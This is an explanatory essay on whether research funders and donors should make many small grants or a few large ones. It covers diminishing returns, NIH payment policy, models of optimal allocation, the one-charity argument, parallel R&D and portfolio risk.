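# Many small grants or a few large ones: diminishing returns and risk in research funding

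## What a grantmaker decides when dividing a budget

Research funders usually receive more good applications than they can fund in full. Suppose a funder has $10 million and forty credible applications, each for $1 million over four years. It can fund ten in full and reject thirty, give all forty a quarter of what they asked for, or give two applicants $5 million each because it thinks they asked for too little. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a literature review, uses "concentration" for giving larger shares to fewer people and groups and "dispersal" for giving smaller shares to more of them.

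### How many, how much and when

A grantmaker dividing a budget makes three decisions that debates about grant size tend to treat as one: how many applicants to fund, how much to give each one, and whether to commit the money at once or in stages. For a given budget, the number of grants determines only their average size. A funder with $10 million and forty recipients can give two of them $2 million each and divide the remaining $6 million among the other thirty-eight.

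Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* that virtually all applicants ask for close to the maximum, so the ceiling in a call for proposals in effect sets the size of the grant. They suggest offering two sizes in the same call, one at the present maximum and one at up to half of it, with the same total budget for each. A funder with $10 million and a $1 million maximum would then make five grants of $1 million and ten of $500,000. If too many applicants choose the smaller grant, though, competition for it rises and the incentive to ask for less weakens.

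The timing of payments matters most to a funder with a yearly budget. Suppose the $10 million comes every year, and each grant runs for four years at $250,000 a year. A funder that pays year by year can keep forty grants going. Grants from earlier years take $7.5 million of each new budget, and the other $2.5 million starts ten new ones. If the funder switches to paying each new grant in full on the first day, that $2.5 million covers only two and a half grants. As the old obligations end over the next three years, the number of new grants climbs back to ten a year, but over the first four years the funder starts twenty-five grants instead of forty.

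The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has paid for more of its grants up front since 2025. Traditionally it promises a grant for four or five years and pays for one year at a time. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, estimates in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that these promises take up about three quarters of the grant money before a fiscal year begins. He also estimates that each four-year grant paid up front displaces three others of the same size. Among new and renewed Research Project Grants (RPGs), which fund specific projects, the share paid up front rose from about 10% in fiscal year 2024 to 25% in 2025 and was 22% in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The success rate of RPG applications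 fell from 19% in 2024 to 13% in 2025 on a similar total budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Applications rose by 13% that year, which alone would have lowered the rate to about 17%. Most of the drop therefore came from fewer awards, and the Congressional Research Service thinks up-front payment is a likely contributor.

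A funder can pay a grant in yearly instalments without reconsidering it each year. The NIH has no legal obligation to pay for a grant's later years, yet Berg notes that it continues 98 to 99% of them, so the yearly payment seldom works as a test. A funder that wanted to decide in stages could give all forty applicants $100,000 each, look at their results after a year, and put the remaining $6 million into the best six.

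### What the next dollar adds

Average return is the total value that a sum of money produces, divided by the dollars in it. Marginal return is the extra value that comes from the next dollar. The two can differ widely. According to figures cited in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018), a first R01, the NIH's standard project grant, yields about five publications over its term, while the same sum given to a scientist as a third R01 yields about one more. The laboratory as a whole still looks productive, so a funder who looks only at its average return will miss how little the last grant added.

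Economists call returns diminishing when each further dollar to the same project or person adds less than the one before. *Diminishing returns*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to give effectively, compares the step from nothing to $500,000 with the step from $4.5 million to $5 million. Both steps add $500,000, but with diminishing returns the first does more.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) explains that marginal return is the slope of the curve on a graph of value against money. The slope may fall from the start, so that the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. It may stay constant, which gives a straight line. Or it may rise and then fall, which gives an S-shaped curve. This curve is nearly flat until funding reaches a threshold, below which a project achieves little.

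Invented figures show how much hangs on the shape. Suppose that all forty applicants are alike, and measure value in arbitrary units.

| Marginal return | Value added by the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th $250,000 | 40 grants of $250,000 | 20 grants of $500,000 | 10 grants of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 400 | 320 | 200 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Rising, then falling | 1, 8, 7, 4 | 40 | 180 | 200 |

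In the bottom row, the best grant size is $750,000. Thirteen such grants produce 208 units and leave $250,000 unspent. The second slice of $250,000 adds the most, but the average return keeps rising as long as the next slice adds more than the average so far, and it peaks at the third slice.

The Centre for Effective Altruism expects returns to fall because organisations take their most cost-effective opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that small organisations also gain from growth. Some costs are fixed, as when a plane with 100 passengers needs as many pilots as one with 200, and a larger staff can specialise. The article addresses donors and job-seekers, and its evidence comes from one charity, Giving What We Can, which had five staff and whose cost per new member was falling as it grew.

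Wahls interprets an analysis from within the NIH as showing that returns to funding laboratories first rise and then fall. Marginal return, measured by citations, peaks at about $400,000 a year per investigator, including overheads. At $200,000 or $800,000, it is about 25 to 40% of that peak. Wahls calls $400,000 the "sweet spot" for funding, but by the arithmetic of the bottom row that is too low. At the peak of marginal return, adding money still raises the average return, so if the curve really has this shape, the best amount per investigator for a fixed budget is above $400,000.

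A funder seldom knows where a threshold lies. The Centre for Effective Altruism holds that true returns often rise over some range of funding, while expected returns, which average over the funder's uncertainty, generally fall. The same uncertainty affects a charity's "funding gap", the amount it can still use. A workable definition compares the charity with the alternatives, so that the gap is filled when the next dollar would do more at the next-best option. The size of the gap then changes whenever the alternatives get better or worse. A strict definition would imply that money beyond the gap achieves nothing, which hardly anyone believes.

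### Projects, people, laboratories and institutions

A funder can concentrate money on a project, a person, a laboratory or an institution, and can spread it at one of these levels while concentrating it at another. For example, a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a funded project and is responsible for it, may hold several modest grants. The NIH estimates that 10.7% of its PIs hold three or more research project grants (RPGs) at once, Cobb (2026) reports. Aagaard and colleagues point out that funders can concentrate money on the same people unintentionally, when several of them have similar ideas of excellence and none checks what the others give.

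By Wahls's count, half of the NIH's research project grant money in 2015 went to about 19% of the funded investigators, and half went to 2% of the funded organisations. A limit on what each scientist may receive would do little to reduce the concentration among organisations if the newly funded scientists worked at the same universities as those already funded.

Evidence about individuals and groups may not hold for departments, universities or regions, and Aagaard and colleagues left out studies of those larger units. Even among studies of individuals and groups, estimates of where returns start to diminish differ widely. In an analysis of 2,938 grants from the NIH's institute for general medical sciences, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000. In a study of 1,755 R01 grants from the NIH's mental health institute, returns on basic research diminished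 only above about $4.5 million. The first figure is a laboratory's funding and the second is the size of a single grant, so both may be right.

A large grant to one project can also serve many people. Scientists from many institutions use the same telescope or particle accelerator, and Gigerenzer and colleagues note that a very large project may provide less money per scientist than a small one.

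### Agencies, foundations and small donors

The NIH, which made more than 64,000 awards a year in 2023 and 2024, has limited freedom in dividing its money. Congress sets the budget each year. Committees made up mostly of outside scientists score nearly every application, an advisory council makes recommendations, and the director of the institute concerned decides. Until November 2025, around half of the institutes relied mainly on a funding cut-off, a review score or rank below which applications go unfunded. For 2026, Congress also barred the agency from committing more to up-front grants than it had in 2025. The fiscal-year deadline also matters. The Association of American Medical Colleges links the burst of up-front grants in the last three months of fiscal 2025 to the push to commit the whole budget before the year ended. When the NIH wanted to limit how many research project grants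 one principal investigator may hold, it first asked for public comment, in its *Request for Information* (2026).

A private foundation can choose either extreme on its own authority. In 2016 the MacArthur Foundation announced a competition that would award $100 million to one idea. Earlier that year Pew divided $8.5 million among 45 Philadelphia organisations fighting childhood poverty, or about $190,000 each (Generocity, 2016).

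A small donor has as much freedom as a foundation but far less effect on any recipient. A gift of $5,000 to a laboratory that spends $1 million a year barely changes the marginal return on further funding. The donor therefore has little need to worry about grant size and can give where the next dollar does the most good. Such a gift is too small to bring a project to the minimum funding it needs by itself, but it can matter a good deal when other donors have already brought the project close.

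### The reasons on each side

Aagaard and colleagues collected the arguments from 92 papers and found that the great majority favour spreading funding widely. Twenty-eight of the papers are opinion pieces, editorials, comments and blog posts, and 44 deal with medical science.

People who favour many small grants argue that returns diminish, so a dollar does more for a new recipient than for one who already has plenty. They add that nobody knows beforehand which project will work, and that reviewers' scores are a weak guide among good applications. They see each grant as an experiment, so more grants mean more approaches tried and more learned. They also think spreading the money is fairer because it gives young scientists, and those far from the best-known universities, a chance to build a career.

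One reason to concentrate funding is that some work needs a team or a machine that small grants cannot pay for. Another is that scientists differ in talent, and the Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* urges the NIH not to hold back its most productive scientists with a low cap on grants. Small grants also create more administrative work for both funders and applicants. Principal investigators spend an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation, according to a survey cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues, and a scientist who relies on small grants has to write more proposals.

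## Dividing a budget when each extra dollar does less

When returns diminish, a funder gets the most from its budget if the marginal return, the value added by the next dollar, is the same in every project it supports. Suppose the next $1,000 would add 5 units of value to one project and only 3 to another. Moving $1,000 from the second project to the first gains about 2 units. The move also narrows the gap, because marginal return falls in the project that gains money and rises in the one that loses it. The funder can keep gaining this way until the marginal returns are equal. A project whose first dollar would add less than that common level should get nothing.

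In 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked how much effort to put into each of several investigations, in a short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. As Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains, Peirce's answer was to give each problem enough effort that its "economic urgency", now called marginal utility, equals that of the others. An online edition of Peirce's papers, *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), gives the rule as a procedure. The researcher begins with the most rewarding study and continues until further work on it is no more rewarding than starting another, then advances both together until a third is equally rewarding.

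Peirce also saw that the value of one study can depend on another. If two studies can replace each other, each deserves less effort than it would alone, though the two together deserve more than either would alone. If they are useful only in combination, both deserve more. The formulas below assume no such dependence, so the values of separate projects add up.

### How much more a better project should get

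To turn the rule into dollar amounts, a funder needs a formula for how a project's value grows with its funding. A common choice is value = a × x^b, where x is the money, a is how productive the project is, and b is the funding exponent, between 0 and 1. Returns diminish faster when b is lower. Quadrupling the money doubles the value at b = 0.5 and roughly triples it at b = 0.8.

*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a reason to expect curves of this kind. It assumes that good opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, with a few outstanding ones and many modest ones. Under that assumption, a funder that takes the best first moves along a power curve.

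The marginal return on this curve is a × b × x^(b−1). At the best division it equals some common level m for every project, and solving for x gives

x = (a × b / m)^(1/(1−b)).

If b is the same for all projects, each project's best grant is therefore proportional to a^(1/(1−b)). At b = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a project twice as productive as another should get 4 times the money. At b = 0.8 the exponent is 5, and it should get 32 times the money.

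The table shows how much of the best possible value a funder gets from each of two simpler policies when one of two projects is twice as productive as the other.

| Funding exponent b | Best ratio of the two grants | Value from equal grants, as a share of the best | Value from funding only the better project, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 to 1 | 99% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 95% | 89% |
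| 0.8 | 32 to 1 | 86% | 99% |

Returns diminish in every row, yet equal grants are never best. At b = 0.8, a funder who gives the weaker project nothing loses less than 1%. Diminishing returns justify equal shares only if the projects are about equally good or the funder cannot tell which are better.

Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, tried the formula on six winners of Austria's START grants for early-career researchers, all in mathematics or theoretical physics. They counted each person's papers in the six years before the award and the six years after it. They assumed funding of €435,780 (a senior postdoc's salary for six years) for the earlier period and €1.2 million (the maximum grant) for the later one. These two points gave a and b for each person, with exponents between 0.14 and 0.62. In this model, equal grants of €1.2 million produce about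 184 papers in total, while the best division of the same €7.2 million would produce about 225.

Based on their figures, that division would give one researcher about €4.5 million, another about €1.9 million and the remaining four between €0.1 million and €0.3 million each. Those four would have less than the postdoc's salary they started on, which is far outside the range of the data, so there is little reason to trust the gain of 41 papers. Navascués and Budroni offer the exercise only as an illustration and call the number of papers a "terrible quantifier".

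When exponents differ, the researcher who publishes the most on an equal grant may not be the one who should get the most money. Here, the researcher who should get the most published about 47 papers on the equal grant. A colleague published 55 but had a lower exponent, and so would have gained less from extra money. The best division also changes with the size of the budget, with most of the money going to people with low exponents when the budget is small and to people with high exponents when it is large.

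### What each grant costs before it produces anything

Suppose a funder has $10 million, all projects are equally good and b = 0.5, so a project's value is the square root of its grant in millions of dollars. One grant of $10 million yields 3.16, ten grants of $1 million yield 10 in all, and a hundred grants of $100,000 yield 31.6. The total keeps rising as the funder splits the money further, provided it can find more projects of the same quality, so the formula taken literally favours a million grants of $10 over any of these options.

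Each grant has costs that must be covered before it produces any result, such as a contract, reports, and some minimum of salary and equipment. If this fixed cost is $0.2 million per grant, the total value of n grants from a $10 million budget is n × √(10/n − 0.2). Ten grants yield 8.9, twenty-five yield 11.2, forty yield 8.9, and fifty yield nothing because the fixed cost uses up every grant. The best choice is 25 grants of $0.4 million.

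In this model, the best grant size is the fixed cost divided by (1 − b). At b = 0.5 it is twice the fixed cost, so half of all the money goes to fixed costs, which produce nothing directly. At b = 0.8 it is five times the fixed cost, or $1 million. The best size does not depend on the budget, so a funder whose budget doubles should make twice as many grants of the same size, if it can still find equally good projects.

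Charities also have fixed costs when they raise money. Giving Evidence's *Don’t spread the love with your Christmas charity giving* (2016) reports that raising and managing one large grant takes a charity's staff 12 hours on average, compared with 70 hours for the smaller grants. The median grant covers 3.8% of the recipient's budget, so a typical charity has to deal with at least 26 funders.

The calculation should include only the costs that an additional grant adds. Scientists write their proposals before the funding decision, so funding more proposals doesn't increase the time spent writing them. Smaller grants increase writing time only later, when recipients apply again.

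### When a small grant achieves almost nothing

A project with a threshold has an S-shaped curve, such as value = x² / (k² + x²), where x is the grant and k is the grant at which the project reaches half of its maximum value. The curve levels off towards 1. In the table, k is $2 million and a budget of $10 million is divided among identical projects.

| Number of grants | Size of each | Value of each | Total value |
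|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | $5 million | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| 5 | $2 million | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | $1 million | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 40 | $0.25 million | 0.015 | 0.62 |

The best grant size is k, where the average return per dollar is highest. A funder who misses k by a factor of two in either direction loses only a fifth of the value per dollar, but one who misses it by a factor of ten loses four fifths.

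Equal marginal returns are no longer enough to identify the best division. Ten grants of $1 million have identical marginal returns, yet they yield less than five grants of $2 million. On this curve the marginal return rises until a grant reaches about $1.15 million. When two equal grants are below that size, moving some money from one to the other raises the total. For example, moving $0.5 million from one of the ten grants to another raises the pair's joint value from 0.40 to 0.42. A funder that suspects a threshold has to compare whole plans, such as five grants against ten, including plans that give some good applicants nothing.

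Navascués and Budroni doubt that thresholds matter as much as the curve implies, because a recipient can spend its money faster. A laboratory with $1 million could spend at the rate of a $2 million grant for half the period and produce 0.25 (half of 0.50) instead of 0.20. If all ten laboratories did this, they would match the five large grants. The argument depends on output being proportional to time, which Navascués and Budroni concede is only roughly true: a thousand postdocs hired for a single day would not get far with a new line of research. It works best where the money pays for salaries, since a laboratory that needs a $2 million instrument cannot pay half the price to have it for half the period.

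### Checking a division by value per dollar

No funder knows a for every project, but a funder can check how it has divided its budget without that information. When value = a × x^b, the marginal return is b times the average return. If b is the same for every recipient and the funder has divided the money ideally, marginal returns are equal, so average returns must be equal too. Large and small recipients should then show the same value per dollar.

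With b = 0.5 and $10 million to divide between the two projects in the earlier table, the best split is $2 million for the weaker project and $8 million for the better one. Both then yield 0.71 per million at the margin. If each received $5 million, the weaker would yield 0.45 and the better 0.89, so money should move to the better one. More generally, a funder has concentrated its money too much if large recipients produce less per dollar than small ones, and has spread it too thinly if they produce more.

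Economists apply this test to firms, where a lasting gap in what firms earn from the same inputs suggests that labour and capital are in the wrong places. In a standard model summarised in *Productivity and Misallocation*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, closing such gaps would have raised output from the same inputs by 43% in the United States in 1997 and by 127% in India in 1994. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) extends the study of misallocation to research funding. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016), a study of researchers in Quebec, found that output rose less than proportionally with funding, which by this test means that funding was too concentrated.

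The test compares recipients with one another, so it does not show how any one recipient's returns change with more money. In an ideally divided budget, value rises in exact proportion to money across recipients, because the better ones have received more. Someone who plotted the results would see a straight line and might conclude that returns are constant, even though each recipient's next dollar does less than the last.

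Comparing value per dollar misleads when exponents differ. Average return equals marginal return divided by the exponent b, and marginal returns are equal at the best division, so people with low exponents produce more per dollar there. Among the six START winners, the one with the lowest exponent would produce about 100 papers per million euros and the one with the highest about 24, but moving money between them would still lower the total. Navascués and Budroni prove that, if returns never rise and the funder sets no minimum grant, equalising value per dollar still achieves at least half of the maximum. For the START winners it achieves 95%, or 213 papers out of a possible 225.

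If everything in one field costs twice as much as in another, the difference only lowers a, and the test still holds. Fixed costs distort the test. A laboratory that must spend half its grant on animals and equipment before it learns anything will show half the value per dollar of a laboratory with the same exponent and no such costs, even when the next dollar does equal good in both. When every recipient has the same fixed cost, the larger ones should show more value per dollar, because the cost is a smaller share of their grants. Equal value per dollar would then be a sign that the larger grants are too large.

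Poor measures of output can make either small or large grants look better than they are. Counting papers understates the value of large grants if they pay for fewer but more important papers, or for data and instruments that other groups use. It overstates the productivity of laboratories that have other funders if the analyst divides all their papers by one agency's money. Mistakes in the funding records also distort the comparison, because a laboratory whose funding is overstated will look larger and less productive than it is.

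Luck and selection errors also produce gaps in output per dollar. Even if a funder divides its money as well as the evidence allows, it may find five years later that some recipients produced ten times as much per dollar as others. Nobody could have predicted that difference, so the test should compare the averages of large groups. An average gap between large and small grants can also arise because the funder trusts inaccurate ratings. Suppose that all applicants are in fact alike, that b = 0.5 and that reviewers rate some of them twice as productive as the rest. A funder that believes the ratings gives those applicants four times as much money as the others, and they produce twice as much, which is half as much per dollar. This gap reflects a real misallocation, which the funder can correct by putting less weight on the ratings.

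### Why a small donor should usually choose one recipient

The rule of equal marginal returns has a surprising result for a person giving a few hundred dollars. In *Giving your all*, an article in *Slate*, Landsburg (1997) argued that such a donor should give everything to one charity. Because so small a gift barely changes the marginal return, the charity where the first dollar does the most good is also the best place for the rest. *The one charity theorem* gives two conditions for this result, that value must change smoothly with money and that the gift must be small.

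Suppose that charities A and B each have $50 million and square-root returns, and that A is 10% more productive. A's marginal return is then 10% higher, and a $1,000 gift to A lowers that return by a thousandth of a percent. The two marginal returns become equal only after A has received another $10.5 million. Each dollar should go where the marginal return is higher, so a donor with $1,000 or $10 million should give it all to A. A funder with $30 million should give the first $10.5 million to A and then divide the rest about 55 to 45 to keep the marginal returns equal, for a total of $21.2 million to A and $8.8 million to B.

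Most people do not give this way. In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null had more than 200 members of American service clubs divide a gift among a charity they already supported and three similar development charities, CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. About 70% gave to more than one of the three. When Null offered to match gifts to one charity at a higher rate, few participants moved all their money to it, and participants gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Null attributes two thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the pleasure of giving, and the rest to dislike of risk.

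Risk aversion is also the most common reason given for splitting a budget. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. The decision theorist Lara Buchak, whose work Snowden discusses, has defended some forms of risk aversion as rational.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines which risks a cautious donor wants to avoid. In its example, Mustafa has $1,000 for a malaria charity or a deworming charity, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, though the malaria charity looks slightly better. Splitting the money cuts the chance that Mustafa's own gift achieves nothing to perhaps 25%, but this is a reason to split only for someone who is averse to risk in the difference they personally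 make.

Greaves and colleagues show how wanting to be sure of having made a difference can leave everyone worse off. Two donors each choose between a safe option, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risks are opposite, so if both donors choose the risky option, exactly four lives are saved. If both want to be sure of having made a difference, they choose the safe option, which saves the same four lives in total but also does the harm. This is a strong argument against splitting as a form of benevolence, but donors who also care about something else, such as the meaning of their own lives, may still have reason to split.

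In *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, Felix Salmon rejects the premise that a person has a fixed sum to give. Someone who hears two appeals may give more in total than someone who hears one. Null's experiment offers some indirect support, since people gave 8% more when they could direct their gifts to particular programmes within a charity. Splitting can do good by raising the total that such donors give, even though the division itself is inefficient.

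Another worry is that one charity would be swamped if everybody followed the advice. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* answers that donors would fill the best charity's needs and then move on to the next. This works if they can see what others have already given. A better reason to split, from Tomasik, is that a donor who tries several new charities can learn which one works and put later gifts there. This applies to donors who will follow the results and still have enough left to give for the lesson to matter. Giving Evidence advises a family foundation with £10,000 a year to make a single gift and spend the time saved on helping the recipient.

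### Why the argument does not carry over to a large funder

A research agency's grant is often most of a project's funding. An applicant who asks for $1 million starts with almost nothing, so the grant takes the project from the steep part of the returns curve to the flat part. The marginal return on the first dollar therefore doesn't predict the return on the last. Snowden likewise concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting funds apply to large grantmaking institutions, not typical individual donors.

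Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has used a model of this kind to divide money between areas. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that in 2021 the foundation modelled returns to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve equivalent to b = 0.625. On such a curve, tripling the money lowers the marginal return by about a third. That year the foundation raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $100 million to $300 million. According to *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021), those charities also set the "bar" for its wider spending on global health and wellbeing. A common bar applies the equal-marginal-return rule by ruling out any grant that would do less good per dollar than the bar.

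The exponent also determines how an area's share should change when the funder gets richer or poorer. If a smaller budget raises the bar by 10%, the best allocation falls by 22% in an area with b = 0.625 and by 17% in one with b = 0.5. Open Philanthropy therefore expected its GiveWell allocation to change more than proportionally with its assets, and its allocations to less elastic areas to change less. It also had to allow for GiveWell finding better opportunities than expected, which would raise a in the formula and call for a larger grant.

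Small donors can compare their own choices with what a large funder's last dollar achieves. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* argues that they should aim to do at least as well as the largest donors do at the margin, after diminishing returns have set in. If they cannot, they can delegate the decision, for example by giving to one of a large foundation's grantees and asking the foundation to reduce its own grant by the same amount.

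## Spreading money when nobody knows which project will succeed

The previous section assumed that a project's value can be predicted from the size of its grant, but funders often don't know whether a project will work. That uncertainty can justify spreading money across many projects, even when small grants are no more productive per dollar than large ones.

### Several attempts at one goal

Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a vaccine against the same disease. Each has a 10% chance of finding one, independently of the rest, and a single success is enough. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%. With twenty laboratories it is 88%. Each extra laboratory adds less than the one before, because its success matters only if all the earlier ones fail. The first adds 10 percentage points, the tenth 3.9 and the twentieth 1.4.

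The funder should keep adding attempts until the next one is worth less than it costs. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, the best number is 16 for a vaccine worth $50 million and 22 for one worth $100 million. A lower chance of success also calls for more attempts, up to a point. For the $50 million vaccine, the best number rises from 11 attempts at a 20% chance to 18 at 5%, but at 2% even the first attempt only breaks even.

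The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages of development. The case for doing so is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

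In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells the main example from a later article by Nelson, published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64%, so the expected cost falls to $88 million despite the extra prototype, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype raises the expected cost to $90.8 million and cuts the expected time to 46.5 months, which is worthwhile if a month's delay costs $1 million.

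Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, finish it if it is good, and otherwise start a second, and a third if needed. This plan has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three parallel prototypes are still cheaper, with a total of $137 million including delay, compared with $146 million for the sequence. If each month costs $250,000, the sequence is cheaper, at $97 million compared with $101 million for the best parallel plan.

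A funder can also combine the two approaches. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and ends as soon as one succeeds. It starts small because an early success saves the cost of all the later projects. Small changes to this plan add little to the cost.

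The best-known case of parallel attempts is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the US authorities were supporting five ways of producing the material for it, each estimated to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Centrifugal separation looked like one of the best methods in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant eleven months later. The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a funder that had backed only the favourite could easily have chosen wrongly.

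### When all the projects can fail together

Ten attempts give a 65% chance of success only if they are independent. Suppose all ten vaccine projects target the same protein, which has a 50% chance of being the right target. If it is, each project has a 20% chance of success; if not, all of them fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success is only 45%, because half the time the target is wrong and all ten fail. Twenty such projects give 49%, and the chance can't exceed 50% however many projects are funded.

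The table divides ten projects among several assumptions. Each assumption has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, and a project whose assumption is true has a 20% chance of success.

| How the ten projects are divided | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All ten on one assumption | 45% |
| Five on each of two assumptions | 56% |
| Two on each of five assumptions | 63% |
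| One on each of ten assumptions | 65% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few changes of approach. An eleventh project on the same protein, with a 10% chance of working, would raise the overall chance of success by 1.1 percentage points. A project with a completely different approach would add as much even if it had only a 2% chance of working. A funder that ranks applications by their individual chances of success would pick the eleventh project and get no more for its money.

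Links between projects' failures can also help a funder. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that a problem in basic research sometimes has one right approach, and nobody knows which it is. If there are ten possible approaches and exactly one is right, ten projects that each try a different one are certain to include it, although each project has only a 10% chance of being right.

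### Why scientists crowd into the same approach

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two competing research teams choose projects that are more similar than is best for society. The projects lie along a line, and those closer together are more likely to succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing. The team with the better result takes the whole reward.

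Suppose two teams compete for a prize. Method A has a 50% chance of being sound and method B a 30% chance, independently, and any team using a sound method solves the problem. If both teams succeed, they split the prize equally. When both use A, the problem has a 50% chance of being solved, and each team can expect a quarter of the prize on average. If one team switches to B, the chance of a solution rises to 65%, but that team's expected share falls to 22.5%, while the other team's rises to 42.5%. Both teams therefore stay with A, because switching would lower a team's own expected share.

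The result depends on the assumption that unusual projects cost more or are less likely to work. Dasgupta and Maskin note that without that disadvantage, both the teams and society would want the projects to be as different from one another as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, analysed a similar winner-takes-all contest and found that neither firms nor society care about correlation between projects for its own sake. In their model, whether firms take too much risk depends on how skewed the discovery dates are and how much the competitors dislike risk. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition among firms widens the range of projects they develop, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication.

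The philosopher Philip Kitcher took a more favorable view of ambition because he compared it with a different alternative. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. If each chemist simply chooses the method with the better prospects, they all use the same one, and nobody is trying the other if it fails.

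In Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n scientists working on it is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as scientists are added. Kitcher assumes at most one of the two methods can work. With N scientists, the chance of success is highest when (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k of them use the better method. If p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3, k is 0.1 and there are 100 chemists, about 53 should use the better method and 47 the other. This gives an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if all of them use the better one. With only five chemists, all five should use the better method.

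Now suppose that the chemists care only about a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Crowding on the better method reduces each chemist's chance of the prize, so people switch until 68 are on the better method and 32 on the other. The chance of success is again about 89%, far higher than if high-minded chemists all chose the better method. Too many chemists still choose the better method, as Dasgupta and Maskin's argument would lead one to expect, but here this lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

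Prize-seeking works less well when a method needs a critical mass of people. A chemist who moves alone to a neglected method of this kind achieves almost nothing, so nobody moves, even if the community would gain from a group doing so. Kitcher suggests that the heads of large laboratories can help, because they can move all their people at once. A funder can do the same by making several grants for a neglected approach together, where a single small one would be wasted. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, also argues that a good division of scientists depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

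Kitcher uses continental drift as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to rule out Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than unanimous rejection would have been, even if the evidence at the time made du Toit's choice unreasonable for an individual.

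### What spreading does to risk

Parallel attempts raise the chance of reaching one goal. The economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory covers a different case, in which an investor holds several assets and adds up their returns. It describes each investment by its expected return, its variance (how widely the return may vary around that average) and its correlation with the others. For any level of risk, some mix of investments has the highest expected return, and the set of these mixes is called the "efficient frontier".

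Suppose a funder has $10 million and a successful project's value is proportional to its grant. One grant of $10 million has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value. With ten grants of $1 million, each has a 10% chance of producing 10 units. The expected total is 10 units either way. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 30 units for the single grant and 9.5 for the ten if they are independent. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, as the vaccine projects do, the standard deviation is 13.4 units, and it would stay above 10 however many projects shared the $10 million.

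Spreading the money here lowers the risk without changing the expected return, so it benefits only a funder who dislikes risk. If one project had even a slightly higher expected return than the others, a funder indifferent to risk would give it all the money. When each project has diminishing returns, spreading the money raises the expected total return, but that gain comes from the diminishing returns and would exist even if every result were certain.

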